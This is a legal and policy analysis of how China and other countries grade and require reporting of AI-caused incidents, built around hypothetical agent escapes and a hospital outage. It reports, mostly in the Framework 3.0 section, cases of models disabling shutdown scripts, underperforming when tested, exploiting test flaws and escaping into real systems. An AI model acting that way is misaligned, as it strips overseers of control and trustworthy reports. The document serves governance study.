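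During an evaluation, a developer's agent gets out of its test environment and connects to three outside servers. It reads no personal data and changes nothing. Article 12 requires actual harm, so the event is only a near miss.

Other rules might still apply, depending on what the agent touched:

- The developer might have to report a security defect within 24 hours under the Network Data Security Management Regulations. A flaw in a product that customers already use is more likely to qualify than a tendency seen only in an unreleased model.
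- If one of the servers belongs to a power company or another operator of critical infrastructure, that operator may have to report it. Huld notes that such operators must report significant threats as well as major incidents.
- If the agent had reached a folder of personal records, Article 57 might apply, because it covers leaks that may have happened as well as those that have.

The official form also has a box for latent security risks, and one for "other" where the operator enters the severity level. These boxes suggest that the authorities are willing to receive reports of near misses, but the form can't create a legal duty to report them.

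### What the catch-all clause can and can't do

The grading guide's catch-all clause can raise the grade of a cybersecurity incident, but it can't bring in other kinds of events, such as the chatbot or the pathogen. In the 2023 draft of the guide, the clause covered "other cybersecurity incidents". Latham & Watkins' summary of the final version has only "other incidents", but operators still use the guide to grade events that are already cybersecurity incidents.

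Even so, the catch-all could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose an agent quietly alters dosage records at a hospital, and 40 patients die. The death toll is the same as in the chatbot case, but this counts as an incident because the agent corrupted data. None of the guide's numerical thresholds is based on deaths or injuries. If the hospital's systems stay online, few people lose access to care and the direct losses are small, the catch-all is probably the only way for the incident to reach even the third tier. An official could also use that clause to classify it as particularly major without an amendment to the rules.

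The hospital would find the clause much harder to use. It has four hours, or one if its network is critical infrastructure, to decide whether the threat or impact is "relatively serious", which it must report, or only of "a certain" level, which it need not. The guide gives no number for either. The terms are so similar that Latham's table uses "serious" for both the second and third tiers, although the guide distinguishes them. Confusing the top three tiers wouldn't change the hospital's deadline, only how quickly the authorities must pass the report on.

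A hospital must cite on the form the specific clause that justifies its grade, and if it relies on the catch-all, it can support that choice only with its own judgement. If it reports, it may be investigated over an incident it could have graded as general. If it doesn't, the authorities may decide months later that the deaths were obviously serious, and penalties are heavier when late reporting leads to serious harm. Some hospitals would report everything unusual to be safe, while others would keep waiting for the harm to reach a numerical threshold and never report. The catch-all will probably be more useful to the CAC after a serious AI incident than to an operator in the first few hours.

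### Zhao Jingwu's case for wider duties

Some Chinese experts think the law places its duties on too few parties. In the Economic Daily article, Zhao Zhiguo says it is still unresolved who is responsible when an agent signs a contract or carries out a transaction on its own, and how to classify an agent's unauthorised acts. He wants clear boundaries between the responsibilities of agents' developers, deployers and operators.

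Zhao Jingwu, an associate professor of law at Beihang University in Beijing, looks more closely at the law in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, published in Legal Daily on 4 December 2026. He notes that attacks by agents often have no human directing them, which is a problem for defences designed to detect malicious intent. He also rejects the usual assumption that developers and service providers have the most control and should therefore carry most of the duties. A user may give an agent far too many permissions, or remove the provider's restrictions to make it more capable. A third party may plant malicious instructions on a web page that the agent later reads. He argues that it is hard to establish who caused the damage when so many people contribute to it.

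His main proposal is to extend network security duties from network operators to the developers, providers, deployers and users of agents. Each party's duties would depend on how much control it actually had over the risk in each case. He does not want companies to escape responsibility by arguing that technology is neutral or that current methods are too limited. He would also extend oversight to the steps where things go wrong, such as an agent's requests for permissions and its collection of data from the web. Developers and providers would have to explain in simple terms what a permission does and what could go wrong, and the parties would keep logs and audit the agent's behaviour to provide evidence afterwards.

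The logs would help with incident reporting, because the operator of a harmed network often can't tell what an agent did or why. The control test would suit a court better than a company with a deadline, because it depends on the facts of each case, which may take weeks to establish. If a developer, a deployer and a user each had some control, each could assume that another would make the report. Zhao Jingwu writes about security duties in general and mentions incident reporting only as one of the law's existing systems, so he doesn't say who should file. One way to adapt his idea would be to keep the operator of the harmed network responsible for reporting, and require any developer or provider that sees signs of harm in its own logs to tell that operator within a fixed time. Unlike the present rule for contractors, this requirement would not depend on the parties' contract.

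## What has China written specifically for AI incidents?

China has written guidance on AI incidents, but as of early December 2026 it appears to have no binding rule requiring anyone to report an incident because AI caused it. The most detailed document is an emergency response guide for generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. It covers some harms that the reporting Measures leave out, including dangerous medical advice, but companies aren't legally required to follow the guide.

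### The emergency guide for generative AI services

The guide comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 took public comments on a draft from 18 to 31 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final version to 15 September 2025, four days after the CAC issued the reporting Measures.

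TC260 took all ten of its incident types for AI from GB/T 20986-2023, the cybersecurity standard that operators also use to choose a type under the Measures. The types are malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, breaches of operating rules, latent security risks, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". The official form for reports under the Measures has boxes for all of these except information content, the type that matters most for a chatbot.

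The committee considered the causes, threats, attack methods and harms of AI incidents when it sorted them into these types, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden model backdoors among the types.

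The guide has four severity levels. Digital Policy Alert translates the draft's names for them as particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, probably from the same four Chinese names that the Measures use. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the final version sets the level by the importance of the affected AI services and data, the seriousness of the business losses, and the level of social harm.

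Providers should report incidents at level 3 and above immediately and lower ones routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes "Grade 1" in the draft guide as the most serious, so "level 3 and above" presumably means the top three levels. The Measures use the same threshold.

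TC260 divides the provider's work into four phases:

1. In the preparation phase, the provider sets up a response team, writes plans for each type and level of incident, and holds drills. It also builds a knowledge base of security risks, maintains lists of keywords and strengthens its defences.
2. For monitoring and early warning, it analyses data from the service and sets up automatic alerts. TC260 recommends monitoring the model's inputs and outputs in real time.
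3. When an incident occurs, the provider assesses it and activates the matching plan. It then investigates, deals with the problem, restores the service and tests it.
4. Afterwards, it reviews its response, runs simulations and records what it has learned.

The preparation measures come largely from another standard, GB/T 20985.1-2017. The whole sequence resembles the one in China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of floods, accidents and epidemics into four phases. The law's last phase is recovery and reconstruction, whereas for an AI service, recovery is part of the response and the last phase is about improving the response to future incidents.

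Monitoring outputs helps with the last of the four tests for a reporting duty, whether the responsible party knows about the incident. A provider that checks only whether its servers are running would not notice a chatbot recommending dangerous doses. Keyword lists suit a search for banned political content but are less promising here, because a fatal dose can appear in a sentence made up entirely of ordinary medical words. The title of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reflects the guide's emphasis on content control, although the guide also covers cyberattacks.

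### What the guide adds to the Measures

The hypothetical health chatbot that contributed to 40 deaths fell outside the Measures because no network, system, data or application was harmed. Under TC260's guide, it would probably count as an information content incident. According to Werner, one example in the draft was an AI system that produced misleading medical information, which the provider had to stop from spreading and correct. Forty deaths would surely be enough social harm for one of the levels that call for immediate reporting.

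The case where a model helped someone make a pathogen might qualify too, since the model's answers were harmful content. But the provider would have to connect an outbreak to conversations that may have taken place months earlier.

The guide probably doesn't cover the agent that left its test environment for nine hours. It implements China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public, and the agent was an unreleased model in its developer's own tests. If the same thing happened in a service already on the market, the provider could record it as a latent security risk or abnormal behaviour.

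The guide creates no legal duty to report. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, distinguishes TC260's technical documents from national standards, which can be mandatory or recommended. In the foreword to another guide in the series, TC260 describes these guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. The guide is therefore weaker than even a recommended standard. The legal duty comes from the Measures, which give a chatbot provider that leaks a million people's records four hours to report.

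TC260 published an early version of its basic security requirements for generative AI in February 2024, and they became a recommended national standard in April 2025. The emergency guide could also become a recommended standard, but it would still not legally require anyone to report incidents.

### AI beside earthquakes and epidemics

In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, released a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security.

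Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. Other statements from that spring support them. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. Still, a place on the list shows what worries the leadership and says little about what anyone must do. It doesn't settle:

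- what counts as an AI security incident
- how much harm makes one an emergency
- which agency takes charge
- whether the developer of the model has to tell anyone.

The list has separate entries for AI security and network data security, which suggests that the leadership sees AI as more than a cybersecurity problem. But the cybersecurity committee issued the detailed documents on AI incidents, and the cyberspace regulator imposed the binding reporting duties. It isn't obvious who would lead the response if an AI model caused harm without involving a network.

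Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they note is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disaster relief. The Measures' top tier starts at a direct loss of about US$14 million, less than a hundredth of the damage in that definition. But the Measures have no threshold for deaths, so the 40 deaths in the chatbot case could reach the minimum for an AI catastrophe without counting as a cybersecurity incident.

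### The amended Cybersecurity Law and the policy on agents

The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, calls for stronger ethical norms and safety oversight, and encourages the use of AI to protect networks. It places no direct obligation on companies. Its language on monitoring and assessing AI risks would give regulators a basis for an AI incident rule, but the article isn't one itself. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, predicts that more specific regulations or standards will follow.

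In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. According to an Economic Daily report that September, they called for security rules covering an agent's development, deployment, use and maintenance. They also proposed to "explore" a system for sharing security information and issuing early warnings across the agent supply chain, meaning the models, software, data and services an agent depends on.

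Such a system could help with harm spread across many organisations. In the earlier example of four online shops using the same faulty customer service agent, the first shop to notice the fault might use the system to alert the other three. But the word "explore" commits the ministries to very little, and a company that learns of a fault may not want to tell its competitors.

Regulators can act on a dangerous agent without an incident rule, as China's did in early 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of unauthorised operations caused by misleading instructions, faulty configuration or a malicious takeover.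 Central regulators then restricted the agent at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down at the first sign of abnormal behaviour. Because the authorities were responding to a risk, they didn't need to establish how much harm the agent had done or assign a severity tier.

### Framework 3.0 and agents that attack on their own

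TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The committee drafted it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026). Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the new version pays more attention to agents because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. In the same interview, Wen said the framework isn't mandatory but regulators can use it to judge companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 杭州网, 2026).

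TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) distinguishes human attackers who use AI from AI agents that attack without being instructed to. While pursuing a legitimate task, such an agent violates the rules, forms its own intention to attack and breaks into an information system. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning.

The committee bases this partly on events that companies and researchers have reported. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others performed worse on purpose when they recognised they were being tested. Some also exploited flaws in their test environment to raise their scores, escaped it, and broke into real systems. A later section examines intrusions of this kind.

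TC260's framework supports reading "attack" in Article 12 of the Measures as including attacks with no human attacker. It describes an agent attacking without orders and calls the result a 网络安全事件 ("cybersecurity incident"), the term used in the Measures' title. The framework isn't an official interpretation of Article 12, but it carries some weight because the CAC issued the Measures and guided the framework's drafting.

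The Measures don't require anyone to report harmless escapes from test environments. This is a weakness if a large incident might happen without notice, as the warning suggests, because such escapes are among the few early signs regulators could hope for.

The framework offers little in place of such a duty. One of its principles is that China should build up laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, which implies that the current system is incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails. In the same report, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry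 Alliance suggested that industry bodies could pass information about incidents to users and security companies.

### Grading a risk and grading an incident

Framework 3.0 also has principles for grading, but they apply to risks rather than incidents. TC260 introduced them in the previous version, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, and the safeguards should match the grade.

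| | Framework 3.0 | Generative AI guide | Reporting Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a grade | An AI risk | An incident at a generative AI service | A cybersecurity incident |
| When | Before any harm | Once an incident has occurred | Once harm has occurred |
| Main factors | Use, level of intelligence, scale | Importance of the service and data, business losses, social harm | Length of outage, people affected, data, losses, spread of illegal content |
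| Purpose | Choosing safeguards | Choosing a response and how urgently to report | Deciding who must report, and how fast |
| Legally binding | No | No | Yes |

The two grades can differ widely. An agent that helps run a power grid would be high risk even if it had worked perfectly for years. A chatbot that suggests recipes would be low risk, but if it leaked the personal records of 10 million users, the incident would be "major" under the Measures. A company that used the chatbot's low risk grade to decide whether to report the leak would miss the reporting deadline.

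A risk grade can still be useful after an incident, because the first factor in TC260's guide is the importance of the affected AI service. A provider that has already assessed its service's risks will find that importance much easier to judge in the first hour.

China's work on risk also covers more kinds of harm than its binding incident scale does. According to China Briefing, a 2026 draft standard for classifying AI applications covers physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harm. Someone grading a medical chatbot under the draft could therefore count the risk that it could injure patients.

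### Frontier safety policies as a way to prepare

Zhang and colleagues reviewed China's rules and guidance in a June 2026 paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They found that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes. Three months later, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which has much more on agents that escape control than the previous version. But the new version is also guidance, so the finding still holds for China's binding rules.

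The paper proposes that China require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model reaches them. The developer must also test for those capabilities regularly. The paper compares these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes, which limit losses once a fire has started.

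China could add the requirement to its existing approval process. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must already register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Under the national standard for that assessment, they document their training data and monitoring plans, and test the model for 31 security risks. Zhang and colleagues would also have them submit a frontier safety policy and test for catastrophic risks. The policy would have to cover several capability thresholds above the model's current level, so that the developer plans safeguards before it needs them.

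Voluntary promises have so far been a poor substitute for binding rules. Three Chinese companies were among the 20 that agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and none of the three had done so when the paper appeared. Eight of the 20 companies had broken the same promise, so the problem isn't specifically Chinese. In a survey cited in the paper, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The paper also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It concludes that binding rules are needed.

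The proposal is sensible, but it would fill only part of the gap. A frontier safety policy sets out what a developer should do when a model becomes more capable, but it doesn't establish whether a hospital must report an agent's mistake. The paper acknowledges that these policies depend on good tests and may miss unforeseen threats. Its other suggestions would do more for incident reporting than the capability thresholds would. It suggests that developers and the authorities set up direct channels for disclosing incidents before an emergency starts. For the recovery phase, it recommends no-blame investigations and exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

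### Developments since September 2026

No binding rule on reporting AI incidents appears to have followed Framework 3.0. The main legal development that autumn was an opinion on liability from the Supreme People's Court. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the opinion makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, so someone who suffers harm must show more than the harm itself. The court's official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for AI in physical form, such as robots.

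The opinion doesn't require anyone to report an incident, but it could make TC260's guide more important. A court deciding whether a chatbot provider was careless might well ask whether the provider monitored the model's outputs and had an emergency plan, as the guide recommends. A provider that had done neither would have a harder time defending itself, even though the guide isn't law.

China is also helping the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, draft guidance on managing security incidents in generative AI services, called X.sim-genAI. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) lists China's industry ministry, two Chinese companies and a South Korean university as the sources of the August revision. The ITU restricts access to the text, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses the same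 ten types and four levels as TC260's guide. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law, so the draft wouldn't by itself create a duty to report incidents.

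## Do the cyber severity scales of other countries leave room for AI?

Most scales outside China also measure effects, so they can usually grade harm that an AI agent causes by mistake. They are harder to apply where a rule depends on who the attacker was, what the attacker wanted, or whether there was an attack at all.

A hypothetical incident shows the differences. A hospital with 250 beds and an intensive care unit uses an AI agent to manage staff accounts and file storage. At 06:00, without being told to, the agent disables the accounts that connect the patient records system to its database. Staff notice at 06:20 and switch to paper. Ambulances go elsewhere and surgeons postpone operations until technicians restore access at 14:00. No data leaves the hospital, and nobody dies.

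### How the United States ranks incidents

The American scale comes from the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, networks, the information on them, or physical infrastructure they control. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and the directive's introduction mentions malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. The hospital's outage clearly qualifies. Some near misses also qualify, because the definition includes imminent danger.

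An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security interests, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A group of related incidents can also be significant together. Officials could therefore treat the deletions at a thousand clinics in the earlier example as one significant incident.

Federal agencies grade incidents with the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which they adopted under the directive. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* sets out its six levels:

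| Level | Name | General definition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the national government or people's lives |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence |
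| 2 | Medium | May affect any of these |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect any of these |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

Incidents at level 3 and above count as significant. The FBI then leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads the technical help, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates intelligence.

The schema measures severity from a national perspective, so one hospital's eight-hour outage is probably level 2. An official could justify level 3 if the hospital had the only emergency department for a large area.

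The directive may change. PYMNTS reported that the Trump administration planned to review and possibly revise it alongside a new cyber strategy, but no replacement appears to have followed. CISA also seems not to have finalized its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment.

### What a scorer could enter for an agent

Besides the general definitions, the original schema has columns for "observed actions" and "intended consequence". The observed actions are stages of an intrusion: preparation, engagement, presence and effect. The intended consequences range from defacing a website to stealing sensitive information, destroying data and causing physical damage.

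The first column works reasonably well for an agent, because the agent had an effect whatever it was trying to do. The second is harder to fill in because the agent's task was to manage accounts, not to deny doctors access to records. An official could enter the consequence that occurred and ignore the word "intended", or leave the column out. Neither choice should change the level much, since the general definitions determine it and, according to a note to the schema, users should consider an incident's scope and scale.

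CISA turns these ideas into a number with its National Cyber Incident Scoring System. The system has eight inputs. CISA's guidelines for federal agencies define most of the possible answers, and the entries below are a plausible set for the hospital:

| Input | Plausible entry for the hospital | About the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Denial of critical services | No |
| Information impact | None, if the records are intact | No |
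| Recoverability | Regular: predictable with existing resources | No |
| Location of observed activity | Level 2, business network | No |
| Observed activity | Effect | Yes |
| Actor characterization | Unknown | Yes |
| Cross-sector dependency | CISA's own weighting | No |
| Potential impact | CISA's estimate of the national impact if the hospital lost all service | No |

"Observed activity" follows ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework*, which the government developed partly to track changes in what cyber adversaries do. CISA's analysts choose the actor type, so the hospital wouldn't have to decide what kind of actor its agent is. But the analysts would need to know that an agent was involved.

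The location input may understate the harm. CISA puts application servers at level 2 of 7 and reserves the higher levels for network management, industrial controls and safety systems. A hospital's records could therefore score low on location even though doctors depend on them.

To calculate the score, CISA multiplies each answer's value by the weight of its category and adds up the results. It then rescales the sum S using the lowest and highest sums possible:

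score = 100 × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

Suppose, for illustration, that all eight inputs had equal weight and each was scored from 0 to 100. If the actor input were 0 and the other seven averaged 60, the overall score would be 52.5. If an analyst gave the actor 80 instead, the overall score would be 62.5, although the harm to the hospital would be the same.

The real difference could be larger or smaller, because US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version of the calculator, uses notional settings that differ from the agency's own. Outsiders therefore can't work out the hospital's actual score. The demo counts an unanswered question as 0. If CISA's own system does the same, an incident with no identifiable actor would get a lower score unless analysts had a suitable answer to choose.

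The agency also asks for the "attack vector", meaning the method of attack, if the reporter knows it. One option, "improper usage", covers an authorised user who violates the organisation's usage policies. That is close to what the agent did, if software with its own account counts as a user. "Other" is the safer choice. With either option, CISA would not learn that AI was the cause unless the reporter added an explanation.

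CISA's newer reporting form, from November 2026, has a similar weakness. It asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, as Mascellino reports, and uses MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do, to describe activity. "Insider threat" is probably the closest of the four. The catalogue is more useful because its entries for misusing valid accounts and removing other people's access accurately describe the agent's actions, whatever its purpose.

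CISA hopes that better data will help it connect incidents that look separate. To do this for AI incidents, it would need to know which model and agent software were involved. CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* page describes AI as a tool that makes adversaries faster.

### CIRCIA's reporting test

For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have one hour to report after its top-level security or IT team identified the incident. A private or county hospital could report voluntarily. An agency must also tell Congress within seven days if it decides that an incident is "major", a designation CISA suggests for incidents at level 3 or above.

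CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, will extend the duty to many companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. They will have 72 hours to report a covered incident, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). The rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 would make an incident reportable if it led to any of the following:

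- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an information system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems
- a disruption of the organisation's business, industrial operations or services
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider, other data host or supply chain.

The first three apply regardless of the cause. The proposal covers hospitals with at least 100 beds, so it would include the hypothetical hospital, and losing its records for eight hours would easily be a serious enough disruption.

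The hospital's lawyers might still argue that this wasn't a cyber incident under CIRCIA, which requires that an event jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority", because the agent had a valid account and therefore had authority. The stronger argument is that permission to manage staff accounts doesn't include permission to cut off patient records. The law governing federal agencies avoids this dispute because its definition also includes violations of security or acceptable use policies. CIRCIA also excludes events that put a system in imminent danger without actually jeopardising it, so it covers fewer near misses than PPD-41.

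The reporting period starts when the hospital reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) describes it as 72 hours from "discovery", but discovery can come before reasonable belief. Staff discover the outage at 06:20, but if they first take it for ordinary maintenance, the hospital may not reasonably believe that a covered incident has occurred until later.

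The final rule could change the test. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it and sought more comments in 2026. According to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), critics had objected that the proposed definition would bring the agency too many low-impact reports.

The final rule went to the White House budget office on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. The text isn't public, and it is unclear how much CISA changed it, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). A narrower definition would presumably reduce reports of minor AI mistakes along with other minor incidents. If the rule dropped the words "regardless of cause", lawyers could more easily argue that an agent's mistake is a malfunction and not a cyber incident.

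### The EU's significant incidents

The EU's NIS 2 Directive has no multi-level severity scale. A hospital must report an incident if it meets the "significant" test described earlier. The directive also defines a higher category, "large-scale" incidents, which exceed a member state's capacity to respond or have a significant impact on at least two member states. That category matters for crisis management but doesn't change the hospital's reporting deadline.

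The hypothetical hospital would have to send an early warning by 06:20 the next morning. The directive sets no minimum number of hours or patients for "severe operational disruption", though national rules may add detail. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, list factors such as how badly the incident affects the service, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. Eight hours of diverted ambulances should therefore qualify as severe.

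The European Commission did set numbers for certain digital businesses, in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. These include cloud, data centre and managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. For them, an incident is significant if it meets any one of several criteria. The general ones include:

- an actual or possible direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower
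- an actual or possible theft of trade secrets
- an actual or possible death, or considerable damage to someone's health
- successful, unauthorised and "suspectedly malicious" access that could cause severe operational disruption.

Other criteria depend on the type of service. A cloud outage is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. A partial outage qualifies if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

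Hospitals don't have to use these numbers, but the companies that supply them with AI may have to. A developer that hosts agents for its customers could well count as a cloud provider, since the directive's recitals include software as a service. A company that runs the hospital's computers, including the agent, would probably count as a managed service provider. If the agent took that company's whole service offline for eight hours, the hospital and the company would each have to report the incident.

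The criterion for deaths has no counterpart in China's grading guide. But it applies only to an "incident", so it doesn't cover fatal advice from a medical chatbot. Any duty to report such a case has to come from other rules, such as the EU AI Act.

Under the regulation, several smaller incidents also count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. A cloud provider whose agent keeps making the same mistake can't avoid reporting just because each loss is small. But the provider counts only its own incidents, so the rule doesn't cover an agent that makes the mistake once at each of a thousand companies.

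Suspected malice can remove a threshold. If a cloud service's data is compromised by an action suspected to be malicious, the incident is significant however few users it affects. Otherwise, the compromise must affect more than 5% of users or more than 1 million users to be significant, unless another criterion applies.

Whether an AI agent's actions count as suspectedly malicious could decide whether a provider reports them. Suppose an agent gets around a cloud provider's access controls to finish a task and alters the files of 200 of the provider's 100,000 customers. The provider must report the incident if it considers the incident suspectedly malicious, but may not have to if it calls it a software error, because 200 customers is far below the 5% threshold. The regulation doesn't explain how to judge malice in software, and a provider has an obvious reason to call the incident an error.

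### Britain's categories and its legal duty

In Britain, the severity scale and the legal duty to report use different definitions. The NCSC's six categories, which presuppose an attack or early signs of one, mostly combine the size of the victim with the seriousness of the impact:

| Category | Name | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or an effect on national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life |
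| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, a large share of the population or the economy |
| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or wider or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to wider or local government |
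| 5 | Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government |
| 6 | Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation |

If a criminal had disabled the hospital's records, the incident would probably be category 3, though the NCSC could choose category 2 if it considered the hospital's work an essential service at national level. If the agent caused the outage, the NCSC would have to treat it as an attack before assigning a category. The NCSC could sensibly use category 3 because the impact would be the same, but the published wording doesn't require it to.

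The *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* create the legal duty to report. They define an incident as any event with an actual adverse effect on the security of network and information systems, whether or not there was an attack. An NHS trust in England must notify the health department within 72 hours if an incident has a significant impact on the continuity of an essential service. The trust must consider how many users the disruption affects, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers. The hospital would therefore probably have to report an incident that the NCSC might decline to grade.

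The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update these regulations. Under the bill, organisations must send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, to both their regulator and the NCSC. It widens the definition of an incident to include events capable of having an adverse effect. It also brings in data centres and larger managed service providers, and some of the companies it covers must notify customers likely to be affected by an incident. That would help a hospital whose supplier runs the agent and sees the problem first. Most of the new duties will not be binding until further regulations are made.

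Britain also has an unofficial scale based on effects. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's experts score events using factors such as the number of people affected and the financial impact, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The Centre aims to tell the public which events did the most damage, so a single hospital's outage would probably be too small for it to score. The NCSC has to sort many more cases while they are still happening. In 2024 it received 1,957 reports of attacks and found 430 incidents that needed its support.

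### Australia's 12 and 72 hours

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, grades incidents from C1, the most severe, to C6, based on the effect, the extent of the compromise and the importance of the victim. Some of the lower effect levels refer to "malicious" attacks, but the highest is a sustained disruption of essential systems, which either a person or an AI agent can cause. The hypothetical hospital incident would probably fall between C1 and C3, depending on whether eight hours counts as "sustained".

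The reporting duty comes from the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* and doesn't depend on that grade. The organisation responsible for a critical asset must report within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident that has a significant impact on the asset's availability. The impact is significant if the asset helps provide essential goods or services and the incident materially disrupts them. For incidents with a lesser actual or likely impact, the deadline is 72 hours.

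The Act treats a hospital as critical only if it has a general intensive care unit. The hypothetical hospital has one, so its first report is due by 18:20, about four hours after the records are available again. The same outage at a smaller hospital without intensive care would create no duty under the Act.

As in the United States, the definition leaves some room for argument. A cyber security incident must involve unauthorised access, modification or impairment, and under the Act these are unauthorised if the person who causes them isn't entitled to. An agent isn't a person, so the hospital could ask instead whether the administrator who set up the agent was entitled to cut off patient records. The administrator surely wasn't, but didn't mean to cut them off, so a lawyer might question whether any person caused the impairment. The hospital shouldn't rely on that argument when it has only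 12 hours to report.

### What India's directions mean by AI

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, named AI in its reporting rules before most other authorities did. Its directions of 28 April 2022 require service providers, data centres, companies and government organisations to report 20 types of incident within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The directions set no severity levels.

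One of the 20 entries is "attacks or malicious/suspicious activities affecting" systems, servers, software or applications related to AI and machine learning. AI is the target in this entry, so it would apply if someone manipulated the hospital's agent, but not if the agent caused harm on its own.

The hospital probably still has to report, because the list also includes the compromise of critical systems or information and unauthorised access to IT systems or data. India's 2013 rules define a cyber security incident broadly, including disruption and unauthorised changes to data that result from a breach of security policy. CERT-In's FAQ on the directions also gives incidents affecting human safety as an example of what organisations must report within six hours. The hospital's report would be due at 12:20, when its doctors were still using paper.

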